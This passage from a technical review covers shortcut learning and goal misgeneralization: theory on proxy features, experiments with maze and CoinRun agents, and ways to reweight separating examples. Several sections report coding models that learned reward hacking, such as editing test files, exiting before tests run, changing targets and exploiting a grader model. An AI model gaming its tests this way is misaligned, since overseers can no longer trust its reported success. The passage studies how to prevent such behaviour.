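The clearest sign that starvation matters comes from changing the loss without changing the data. The researchers replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that well-fitted examples stop influencing training. They tested a variant of this penalty on celebrity photographs, where the intended goal was to tell blond hair from dark and the proxy was gender. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Standard training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group.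 With the penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. The margin was the same both times, so the margin a designer needs must depend on the loss function as well as the data. The researchers did, however, tune the variant's four settings for this task.

Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training set, while the digit's shape could predict only 75% of the labels because the rest were noise. Standard training scored 23.7% on a test set that mostly reversed the colours, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. But the intended feature, shape, had a negative margin, so following colour gave higher training accuracy with or without starvation. The settings for every method in the comparison were also chosen using the test set, which requires knowing in advance which feature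 is intended.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that a network trained on another version of the coloured digits learned colour quickly but came to rely mainly on the digit later in training. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the label. Smaller batches made it rely less on colour. In the paper's theory, too, training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the intended feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature, so it does not address whether the subnetwork for the intended feature forms at all.

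These results all concern classifiers, and none of the theorems covers reinforcement learning. A similar effect seems likely there, because an agent that already earns nearly full reward on ordinary levels has little left to learn from them.

### A case where the proxy provably wins

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses both the early race and the later starvation in a network whose features change as it trains. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match (exclusive or, or XOR). The third value equals the label except on a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining values are random. The intended rule compares the first two values, and the proxy copies the third. Since the labels are always correct, λ is both the separating share and the margin.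 The proxy is also the easier rule, because neither of the first two values alone gives any information about the label.

The network has one hidden layer and trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third value comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. After that, the two weights reinforce each other.
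2. The weight on the proxy then grows exponentially. Its rate is proportional to ½ − λ, the same dependence on the separating share as in the toy race. The XOR feature grows exponentially too, but the proxy gets an early boost that is larger by a factor of about √d, or 100 when d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the third value on nearly all inputs.
3. For the rest of training, the network is about as confident in its right answers on ordinary examples as in its wrong answers on separating ones. The proxy's growth slows down, and growing confidence suppresses the XOR feature exponentially.

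LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on separating ones, where the two rules disagree. This happens even though the network has seen enough data to learn XOR if the proxy had been absent. The probability of this outcome, over the random initial weights and batches, approaches 1, so the intended rule's win rate across seeds goes to zero.

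The toy race gives middling win rates, whereas the random seed hardly matters in the theorem. The difference is probably because the theorem assumes many hidden units and very large batches, so random differences average out. In the race, this would correspond to a small σ. The large batches may also explain why the theorem doesn't contradict the finding that small-batch training favours the intended feature, since a large batch behaves more like the whole dataset.

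The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, and it requires λ to become small compared with 1/log d without specifying how small. It therefore doesn't establish 1/log d as the margin a designer needs. The value of 1/log d is about 22% for inputs with 100 values and 7% for inputs with a million, but a designer with million-value inputs can't conclude from this that an 8% margin is safe or that a 6% margin is unsafe.

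### Later learning when the share stays constant

The condition on λ matters only in the last phase. If λ stays constant as d grows, the proxy still gets ahead early on, but the separating examples eventually counteract it. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this case preliminary. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough λ, the weights on the proxy grew, then shrank, and several hidden units learned the XOR feature around step 500. Some units followed XOR and others followed the proxy, with more XOR units at higher λ. In the runs with the highest λ, the network eventually classified both ordinary and separating examples perfectly. But it never completely lost the proxy, so a network that passes tests on separating examples may still contain units that follow the wrong rule.

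They also worked out how long the intended feature takes to catch up in an idealized network with one hidden unit. Starting from the point where the proxy has stopped growing, the XOR feature grows exponentially at the rate:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the weakened pull from the earlier calculation, 0.039 at a share of 2%. The XOR feature overtakes the proxy after a time of:

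τ* = log(√γ*/w₀) / R(λ), with γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

where w₀ is the XOR feature's size at the start, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.001 and the learning rate of 0.05 from their simulations, the formula gives about 370 steps at a share of 10%, 1,000 steps at 2% and 11,400 steps at 0.1%. On this account, a small separating share delays the intended feature but doesn't rule it out.

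The formula is only plausible for small shares. R(λ) peaks at about 18% and falls to zero at 50%, where the third value carries no information about the label. This would mean that the network can't learn XOR once the proxy is removed, which is false. The error comes from assuming that the unit's output weight is tied to the strength of its proxy feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't claim that the formula holds near 50%, and they leave a full analysis of the constant case open.

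If the delay is real, a designer could easily stop training too early. When the separating share is 2%, a network that follows the proxy already gets 98% of examples right, so its average score makes training look nearly finished. But training for longer may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer in one of their mazes, which improved robustness only slightly.

### What imperfect training permits

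Another approach is to ignore how training proceeds and consider only which policies it might produce. In the tolerance argument of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as near-optimal if α is no larger than the tolerance ε. Their formal version, Theorem 1, adds how badly such a policy can do in deployment. If a fraction β of deployment situations separate the goals, with β larger than α, and pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than C in each of them, some policy within the tolerance falls more than βC short of the best return in deployment.

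For example, let α and ε both be 1%, β be 90% and C be 0.8. A policy could then come within 0.01 of the best return in training and fall more than 0.72 short in deployment. The designer can't rule this out by checking that training reached its tolerance, because the policy passes that check.

The theorem doesn't give a win rate or show that a share just above ε is safe. In the same paper's mazes, standard training stopped failing at shares between about 1% and 10%, depending on the maze.

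The arithmetic behind Theorem 1 can also yield a guarantee, although the theorem doesn't state one. Suppose that each time a policy pursues the proxy in a separating situation, it loses at least c. If it does so in a fraction f of those situations, it loses at least αfc on average. A policy within the tolerance must therefore satisfy:

f ≤ ε/(αc)

With ε = 1%, α = 5% and c = 1, the policy can pursue the proxy in at most 20% of separating training situations. Lowering that limit to 1% would require every training situation to separate the goals. If training reached a tolerance of 0.1%, it would be enough for 10% of situations to separate them. This bound applies to every seed whose run reaches the tolerance, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about availability or growth rates. It does require that the reward is correct, that ε is known, and that deployment resembles the separating situations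 in training.

### Comparing the assumptions

In a simple enough model, researchers can calculate exactly how much a system relies on a proxy. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's components. They measured reliance on the proxy by replacing the intended part of each input with an unrelated one and checking whether the prediction still varied with the original label. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the expected reliance is zero, even if the proxy is closely correlated with the intended feature. With a penalty, they derived a formula for the reliance from the penalty's strength and the data's covariance, which is how much each component varies and how closely it varies with the others.

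A two-input example shows how the margin affects the weights. Let the intended feature and the proxy each be +1 or −1, with the label equal to the intended feature. If the separating share is 2%, meaning the two features differ in 2% of examples, their correlation is 0.96. With a penalty that adds 0.1 to the variance of each feature in the equations for the weights, the intended feature gets a weight of 0.62 and the proxy gets 0.33. At a share of 10%, the weights are 0.81 and 0.14. The designer can't safely choose the penalty by ordinary testing, because Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a larger penalty still increases reliance on the proxy.

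Linear regression with a penalty has a single solution for any given dataset, so initial weights make no difference to it. That makes an exact answer possible, but it also removes much of what a designer worried about seeds wants to know. The other results give up exactness or generality in different ways:

| Result | Main assumptions | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Toy race | Two features, exponential growth, random starting strengths | A win rate, from made-up inputs |
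| *Gradient Starvation* | Fixed kernel, two labels, two weakly coupled features | A direction: a stronger proxy weakens the response to the intended feature |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | One hidden layer, random binary inputs, one proxy, fresh data at each step | A win rate of zero in the limit, if the separating share shrinks fast enough |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Correct reward, training may stop anywhere within ε of the best return | Whether the proxy can win, but not how often |
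| Bombari and Mondelli | Linear model, Gaussian inputs, known covariance | The exact reliance on the proxy |

The designer of a large model can find α for every proxy on the list by counting, and can estimate q by carefully rechecking a sample of separating examples. The designer can't measure most of the other inputs.

To find ε, the designer would have to know the best achievable return. An algorithm can compute that for a small maze, but nobody knows the highest score a language model could earn from a reward model across all possible prompts. The reward may also level off during training because the model is stuck, so a flat reward curve doesn't show that ε is small.

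Estimating σ, the spread in starting strengths, would take many complete training runs, including pretraining. Starting strength also fits fine-tuning poorly. A pretrained model may already represent both the intended goal and the proxy, perhaps with the proxy far ahead, so the tiny random starts in the race and the XOR analysis don't describe it. The availability ratio, r, is also hard to estimate, because availability changes with pretraining, the amount of data and the training budget. To obtain the covariance in Bombari and Mondelli's formula, the designer would have to say which parts of the input belong to the intended feature and which to the proxy, but in a written answer, honesty and a confident tone don't occupy separate words.

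The required margin also depends on the number of proxies, but each of these models has only one, which LaBonte and Muthukumar list as a limitation of their work. In the toy race, an intended feature that beats each of ten proxies on 99% of seeds could beat all ten on as few as 90% of seeds. Real tasks may have many more than ten proxies, including many that no one has listed.

The designer could instead train small models at several separating shares, fit σ and r to the observed win rates, and extrapolate to a larger model. But a target of 99% or more depends on the far tail of the distribution of starting strengths, and a few small runs give little information about that tail. The extrapolation would also have to hold when the architecture changes, and in Chou and Hoang's experiments, going from one layer and one attention head to two of each reversed the effect of the margin.

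## Adding training situations in which the goals come apart

Theory gives no target for the share of training situations that should separate the intended goal from the proxy, so a designer has to find one by experiment. The designer can add these situations to the training environment, vary how common they are, and see when training stops producing the proxy. Researchers have done this in small video games and mazes, where a program generates the levels and the reward is always correct. It is harder in language-model training, because the grader often rewards the proxy behavior in the same situations that separate the goals.

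### Building separating levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes for this purpose. In one, called Cheese in the Corner, a mouse on a 13 × 13 grid earns one point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy is to go to the top left corner. Their procedure carries over to other environments:

1. Identify what ties the two goals together. Here it is the position of the cheese.
2. Write a generator for ordinary levels. It puts the cheese in the corner, turns each other square into a wall with probability 25%, and starts the mouse on a random open square.
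3. Write a second generator that breaks the tie. It puts the cheese on any open square.
4. For each training level, use the second generator with probability α and the first one otherwise.
5. Check how many levels from the second generator really separate the goals.

The last step matters because some randomly generated levels don't reward the intended goal over the proxy. In about 7% of the second generator's levels, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no behaviour earns reward. In slightly under 1%, the cheese lands in the corner by chance. A nominal share of 10% is therefore an effective share of about 9.2%.

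Other levels separate the goals only weakly. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a mouse that only seeks the corner will pick up the cheese by accident and still get the full reward. To measure this, the designer can run a proxy-seeking policy on the new levels and count how often it earns the reward. Langosco and colleagues computed a baseline like this for CoinRun by treating the coin as invisible and measuring how often an agent would still have touched it.

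### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, changing only how often the coin appeared at a random reachable spot instead of at the right-hand end of the level. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The researchers measured capability failures by how often the agent died or got stuck on training levels. They measured goal misgeneralization by how often the agent reached the end without the coin on test levels with randomly placed coins.

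Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often helped further. Every agent had trained on varied layouts, including those that never saw the coin out of place, so varying the layouts alone had not produced this reduction.

The experiment doesn't show that 2% is enough for reliability. Higher shares still helped, so some failures must have remained at 2%. It also doesn't show that 2% is necessary, because it included no shares between zero and 2%. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end missed the coin less often than a policy that ignores it would, so they may have had a weak tendency to collect coins.

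A further test shows that one agent can learn two proxies. The agent's actor, which chooses moves, had learned to go right, while its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to go to the wall. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor kept going right and passed through it in all 114 trials. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and in 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

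### When the goal moves only a little

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, from size 1 to size 16. They tested every agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents found the cheese more often as the training region grew, but to the researchers' surprise, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

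A designer could not have predicted this from the separating share for "go to the corner". In a region with nine open squares, the cheese is outside the exact corner in eight levels out of nine, so the share is 89%. But a broader proxy, "go to the upper right and look for the cheese there", still earns full reward on every level, so its separating share is zero. Moving the cheese a short distance removes only the narrow proxy. To remove the broader one too, the designer has to move the cheese across the whole range of positions the agent might meet in deployment.

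When Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the cheese in their separating levels to a square at the corner, standard training scored poorly whatever the size of the square. The low share of separating levels may have contributed to this, along with the cheese's placement.

### Thresholds under a fixed mix of levels

The main experiments varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training drew new levels from the same mix throughout the run. The last column of the table gives the α at which agents began to do well on separating levels under standard training.

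| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels they scored highly by the proxy's standard.

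The smallest shares gave the agent very few separating levels to learn from. Training used 256 copies of the environment in parallel. If each copy received one new level per update, a 1% share gave an average of 2.6 separating levels per update. At 0.1%, about 77% of updates contained none. At 0.001%, a run of 200 million steps contained about 16.

One reason the thresholds differ is the proxy's availability, meaning how easy it is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids. The cheese appears on one grid, but the researchers marked the dish on six identical grids to make the proxy easier to learn. When the dish had only one grid, standard training was fairly robust even with a small share of levels that separated the goals, and it failed more often as grids were added. The 1% threshold therefore applies to the six-grid version and would have been different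 if the dish had been represented differently.

The reward lost by pursuing the proxy also varies, though the study didn't test whether this explains the thresholds. Touching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes there first loses the whole reward. In Keys and Chests, collecting unnecessary keys mostly delays the chests. Rewards lose 0.1% of their value with each step, so a 30-step detour makes a chest worth only about 3% less, unless the agent runs out of time. When each separating level penalizes the proxy less, training needs more of these levels to favor the intended goal as strongly. The size of the loss can't explain the high threshold in Cheese in the Corner, since a mouse that stays in the corner also loses the whole reward. The proxy there is a fixed place, which may be easier to learn than an object that moves from level to level.

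Training time also matters. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. Agents trained at lower shares did not match the methods that select levels adversarially, even after 1.5 billion steps.

These thresholds describe averages over seeds, not win rates. The study reports the mean score and its standard error, using eight seeds for Cheese in the Corner. If seven of the eight agents scored 0.9 and the other scored 0.1, the mean would be 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, which would look like a good result with a little noise.

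For the first of the eight seeds, the researchers mapped where each policy failed by testing it on a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Policies trained with higher shares were reliable in more positions, but some still failed in others, so a middling average doesn't necessarily mean that some seeds failed completely. Even eight good agents out of eight wouldn't establish a high win rate, because a true rate of 69% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

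### Graders that reward the shortcut

In a typical coding environment, a language model receives a programming problem and gets a reward if its program passes a set of tests. The intended goal is to solve the problem, and the proxy is to make the tests pass by any means. The two goals diverge when the tests accept a program that doesn't solve the problem, and the reward then reinforces the proxy. Researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

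*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an extreme case, an environment built to produce models that cheat. It contains 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program should fail, while a program that exits before the tests run passes. On every problem, the intended and proxy goals lead to different behavior (α = 1) and the reward favors the wrong one (q = 1), so the margin α(1 − 2q) is −100 points.

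Most flawed graders accept both the correct solution and the shortcut, so that formula doesn't apply directly. The designer can instead compare the expected reward from pursuing each goal. If honest attempts pass with probability s and the shortcut passes with probability h, the proxy's advantage is h − s. A model that can solve 40% of problems and knows a trick that always passes would raise its pass rate by 60 percentage points by switching to the trick. Better problem-solving narrows this gap but can't reverse it, because no pass rate can exceed 100%.

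*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which both the flawed reward and the true one are easy to compute. The model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives two files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass by writing a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target or making the test always return "true". The training reward depends on whether the answer passes the test, plus a small component for formatting. The researchers separately check the expression against the original problem but don't use the result in training.

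Of eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the arithmetic. One of the two ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. So a model can keep to the intended goal for a whole training run even when the shortcut earns more reward, probably because it rarely tries the shortcut. This protection is fragile, because several of the six learned to cheat after the researchers first trained them on example solutions, about 1.2% of which were cheats. One of them then cheated on 96% of problems.

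Cheating can also appear late in training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using incomplete tests with three loopholes, and scored it separately on complete tests. The training score rose to 0.86, but the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the rate of cheating approached 0.65. Honest solutions dominated early in training, so a designer who checked only then would have found little wrong.

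### Errors that add up to a proxy goal

Some grader errors do much less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on the same 250 problems, changing only the tests that set the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other used about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each version with five seeds for 400 training steps.

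On new problems scored with the larger test sets, the model trained on the better tests beat the model trained on the original tests by only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The original tests had overstated success in training by 8.37 points, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training. Zhang audited the 2,821 programs that only the original tests had accepted and found that about 48% were actually wrong.

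The likely explanation is that each gap in the tests lets through a wrong program specific to one problem. Learning that program doesn't help with the next problem, so the model doesn't learn a proxy goal from these errors. Exiting before the tests run, by contrast, works on every problem. However, Zhang's result comes from small models and short runs, and a more capable model might find a pattern in the gaps.

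An overall error rate can't distinguish these cases. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training in terms of J, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On separating examples with two options, J equals 1 − 2q. In the model, correct answers take over when J is positive, and wrong ones do when it is negative. But in the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), neither J nor the overall error rate reliably predicted what happened when the errors followed a pattern.

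For example, a grader that accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But if all the wrong programs it accepts use the same trick, and the trick always works, J for that trick is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. The designer therefore has to estimate q separately for each proxy on the list.

### Removing the shortcut or refusing to reward it

We can repair an environment like this by removing the shortcut or by stopping it from raising the score, and the two repairs affect the margin differently. *Maco-RL* (2026) used both when training models on software tasks. It deleted the finished solutions that its models had found in the project's change history and in leftover copies of the code. It also restored the original test files before scoring, so that editing a test no longer changed the result.

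Deleting the copies reduces the separating share for "copy the solution" to zero. This raises the margin from negative only to zero, because training still gives the model no reason to avoid copying when a copy is available. When the test files are restored, the model can still edit them but earns no reward for doing so. That is a separating situation with a correct reward, so the margin becomes positive. If a shortcut will exist in deployment, the designer needs this second kind of repair.

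The difference matters when interpreting results such as those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). Hardening the benchmark's environments cut the exploit rate of already-trained models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. This shows that designers can close loopholes without making the tasks harder, but not that the models would avoid exploiting a new loophole.

Repairs to training environments also need checking. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model judged whether new tests blocked known exploits. It judged that a test blocked an exploit in 61 cases, but running the code showed that 30 of those judgments were wrong and that only one of seven supposedly repaired tasks had actually been repaired.

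Refusing to reward a shortcut teaches the model nothing unless it tries the shortcut. Many of these studies use GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), only 19 of 174,760 answers from the starting model used any of 14 known kinds of cheating. At that rate, a group of eight answers would include a cheating attempt about once in 1,150 problems. In groups without one, the reward can't favour honest work over cheating, even if the designer has added many situations where the intended and proxy goals call for different behaviour.

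The difficulty of the training problems also affects what the model learns. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one answer in eight earns a reward, it scores about 2.6, compared with 1.0 when half of them do. On a very hard problem, the only rewarded answer may be a cheating one, which then gets a large boost. If the grader correctly rejects it, all eight answers get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Situations that separate the intended goal from its proxies should therefore be most useful on problems the model can sometimes solve honestly, although none of these studies tests that directly.

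The outcome still varies by seed. In the same study, the trained model learned to exploit one language-model judge on all three seeds, but exploited that judge's base model on only one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated in 325 coding runs. Runs with the same settings reached that point at different times. When they used five runs to predict the median time for five others, the average error was 23.5%.

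The order of training problems also affected cheating. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made it worse, while an order chosen with the help of a simulator let training continue almost twice as long before cheating took over. The better order only delays cheating, because the grader still rewards the shortcut.

### The grader as a proxy

Even a perfect grader does not eliminate the proxy "do whatever the reward function marks as correct", because the intended goal can at best score equally well. Beigi and colleagues switched a model from training on flawed tests to training on correct ones. Cheating fell, to 3% according to Zhang. But when questioned directly, the model could still recognize what flawed tests would accept, and it quickly resumed cheating when the researchers brought those tests back.

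A designer could try to separate the goals by showing the model one set of tests and rewarding it based on a second, hidden set. A program that only satisfies the visible tests would then get no reward. This gives the intended goal a positive margin over "pass the tests you can see", but its margin over "satisfy whatever determines the reward" is still zero at best.

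## Making rare separating examples count for more

A designer whose dataset is fixed, or whose environment seldom produces separating situations, may have only a few separating examples and no easy way to add more. Training can still give those examples more influence. Some methods weight them more heavily or select them more often, and some training settings have a similar effect without changing the data.

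### Reweighting

The simplest approach multiplies the loss on every separating example by a weight, w. If the separating share is α, training then behaves on average as if the share were:

Effective share = wα / (1 − α + wα)

If separating examples make up 0.1% of the training data (α) and each gets a weight of 100 (w), their effective share is about 9%. In the toy race with equal availability, that would raise the intended goal's win rate from about 50% to 83%. An effective share of 10% needs a weight of 111, and 20% needs 250, but no weight helps if the data contains no separating examples.

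However, weighting separating examples more heavily increases their influence without adding information. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 100 separating ones, each with a weight of 100. By the usual formula for effective sample size, averages over this dataset are about as noisy as averages over 11,000 equally weighted examples. The noise also comes in bursts. About 90% of random batches of 100 contain no separating example, and when one appears, it accounts for about half of the batch's total weight. The designer could smooth this out by drawing separating examples more often instead of weighting them, but each one would then appear about 91 times in every 100,000 draws.

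Repetition on that scale makes memorization more likely. A large network can learn the right answers to 100 particular examples and keep using the proxy everywhere else. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 100 makes little difference. The designer would see perfect training accuracy on the separating examples and might conclude that the network had stopped using the proxy.

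Reweighting doesn't correct errors in the reward either. The margin formula still applies, with the effective share in place of α. If q is 0.6, reweighting changes the margin from −0.02 points to −1.8 points.

### Finding the examples through a network's mistakes

The designer has to know which examples separate the goals before weighting them. Measuring a listed proxy's predictivity already identifies these examples. For an unlisted proxy, the designer can train a network that follows the proxy and look at which examples it gets wrong.

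Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an early method of this kind:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network from scratch, with a higher weight on those examples.

Stopping early matters because a network that trains for long enough will memorize the separating examples, and the list of mistakes will be empty.

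The list also includes mislabelled examples, which can easily outnumber the separating ones. Suppose 0.1% of examples separate the goals and another 1% have the wrong label. If the first network misclassifies both groups and nothing else, a weight of 100 raises the separating examples to about 5% of the total weight and the mislabelled ones to 48%. The intended goal would then agree with only 52% of the weighted labels.

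In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) try to distinguish examples where the proxy fails from examples that are hard for other reasons. They train two networks and score each example by its average loss during training, which earlier work had linked to how much a network must memorize the example.

The first network is meant to learn only the proxy. After each pass through the data, every example gets the weight e^(−loss/median loss). An example the network fits perfectly gets a weight of 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. Examples where the proxy works therefore count for more and more as training continues.

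The researchers then freeze the first network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs before computing the loss. The second network therefore starts with the same uneven learning signal as a network that has already learned the proxy. If the first network gives odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the proxy's answer, each separating example initially affects the second network 49 times as strongly as an ordinary one, so the odds act like the weight w.

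Each example now has two scores. A high loss in the first network suggests that the proxy fails on it, and a high loss in the second suggests that the intended feature is hard to make out. The selection goes as follows:

1. A clustering algorithm divides the examples into two groups, using the first network's scores and how its loss on each example changed during training.
2. The method fills its quota, such as 10% of the dataset, with random examples from the high-loss group.
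3. If that group runs out, the method fills the remaining places from the low-loss group. For a large quota, it takes the examples whose intended feature is easiest. For a small one, it takes a spread from easy to hard.
4. A new network trains on the selected examples in the ordinary way.

Discarding ordinary examples raises the share of separating ones. In one dataset of coloured digits, only 0.5% of the training images separate digit from colour, so they can make up at most 5% of a selection that keeps a tenth of the data. In Waterbirds, where the share is 5%, separating images could make up half of a selection that size.

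The next table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over three seeds. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two more image datasets with known shortcuts. Every column after the first uses 10% of the data.

| Dataset | All data | Random | Largest early errors | Balanced using known groups | Fazla and Hashemi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 1.8 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
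| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 51.1 | 28.5 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

Picking the examples with the largest early errors worked well on Waterbirds but did worse than picking at random on the last two datasets. A large error can mean either that the proxy fails or that the picture is hard to read, and a single score does not separate the two. With two scores, the method roughly matched or beat a selection that used the true groups. Just Train Twice has a published score of 86.0 on Waterbirds, but it used validation images with known groups, which Fazla and Hashemi did not use.

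The improvement came with lower average accuracy on some datasets. On Waterbirds, it fell from 98.0% to 92.8% because the final network saw far fewer typical images. Three seeds are too few to estimate a win rate, although the results for coloured digits suggest that the selection affects reliability as well as the mean. The reported spread there was 1.3 points for the two-score method and 13.8 points for the selection that used known groups.

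### The proxy has to come first

Both methods assume that the network learns the proxy before the intended goal. Fazla and Hashemi prove that this happens in a very wide network under a condition that, with α as the separating share, reads:

β_s(1 − 2α) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the proxy and the intended feature. When this holds, there is an early period in which the expected loss is below log 2 on every ordinary example and above it on every separating one. A network that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, so the proxy's failures stand out. In the toy race, the proxy grows faster under the same condition. At a share of 0.1%, it only has to be slightly more available than the intended feature, and at 10% it has to be 1.25 times as available. The XOR theorem likewise gives the proxy an early lead.

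The expected loss is an average over initial weights, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold for every seed. If the two features are about equally available, the first network may follow the proxy on one seed and the intended goal on another. When it follows the intended goal, the examples it gets wrong will mostly be hard or mislabelled, and giving them more weight could make training worse. Running the first stage on several seeds and comparing the lists of misclassified examples would reveal this variation.

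Reward hacking may break the assumption altogether. In Beigi and colleagues' coding runs, honest solutions dominated early in training and cheating took over later. A model stopped early would have failed on problems it found difficult, and those failures would be of little use for identifying which problems separate honest work from cheating.

When there are several proxies, giving more weight to one proxy's failures can shrink the intended goal's margin over another. Suppose that proxy A fails on 1% of examples, proxy B fails on a different 1%, and the first network learns A. If the designer gives A's failures a weight of 100, they make up about half of the weighted data. The margin over A rises from 1 percentage point to about 50, but the margin over B falls to about 0.5 because B gives the right answer on all the examples that gained weight. The designer would then have to repeat the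 procedure for B while keeping the weights that deal with A.

### Regret in place of loss

In reinforcement learning, a low return doesn't identify a separating level in the way that a high loss can identify a separating example. The level may be hard, or it may be impossible. Regret allows for this by comparing the policy with the best possible policy on the same level:

Regret of policy π on level θ = best achievable return on θ − return of π on θ

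In a maze where the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse, the best return is about 0.98 after the discount for delay. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98. If walls cut off the cheese, the mouse also earns nothing, but its regret is zero because no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training that concentrates on low-return levels instead. Impossible levels have the lowest returns, so a program that selects for low return tends to choose them, and the agent learns nothing from them. The resulting agents were not competent on any kind of level.

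Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. The minimax regret objective asks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

minimize over policies π: the maximum, over all mixes of levels Λ, of the expected regret of π on Λ

While the agent trains, a selection program called the adversary searches for the mix of levels on which the agent does worst. The objective doesn't include the share of separating levels in the original environment, so a level that occurs once in a million counts as much as a common one if the policy does badly on it.

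Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows what this achieves. Suppose training reaches a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Then:

1. Some policy is optimal on every level, because the agent can see which level it is in. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. The trained policy's regret is at most ε on the worst mix, and so at most ε on any mix.
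3. Deployment is one such mix, so the policy's return there is within ε of the best achievable.

Under standard training with α and ε both at 1%, a policy could fall more than 0.72 short in deployment. Minimax regret with the same ε limits the shortfall to 0.01. If pursuing the proxy in a separating level increases the shortfall by at least c, a policy trained with minimax regret can do so at most ε/c of the time in that level, compared with ε/(αc) under standard training. Minimax regret therefore gives the guarantee that standard training would give if every level separated the goals.

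The theorem requires the adversary's search space to include the separating levels. If the adversary finds only a mix whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. The agent also has to see everything relevant about its level. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite first moves, and a wrong move loses the whole return of 1. The agent can only guess, which leaves a regret of at least 0.5 in the worst case. A policy that also pursues the proxy on other levels, with a regret of 0.5 there, then has the same worst-case regret as one that doesn't, so the objective no longer favours the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refined versions of minimax regret could deal with this.

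### Replaying and editing levels

No program can find the worst mix exactly in a large environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations in their mazes. The first is a form of prioritized level replay:

1. Draw a batch of new levels from the ordinary training mix and run the current policy on them without training.
2. Estimate the regret on each level and keep the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096.
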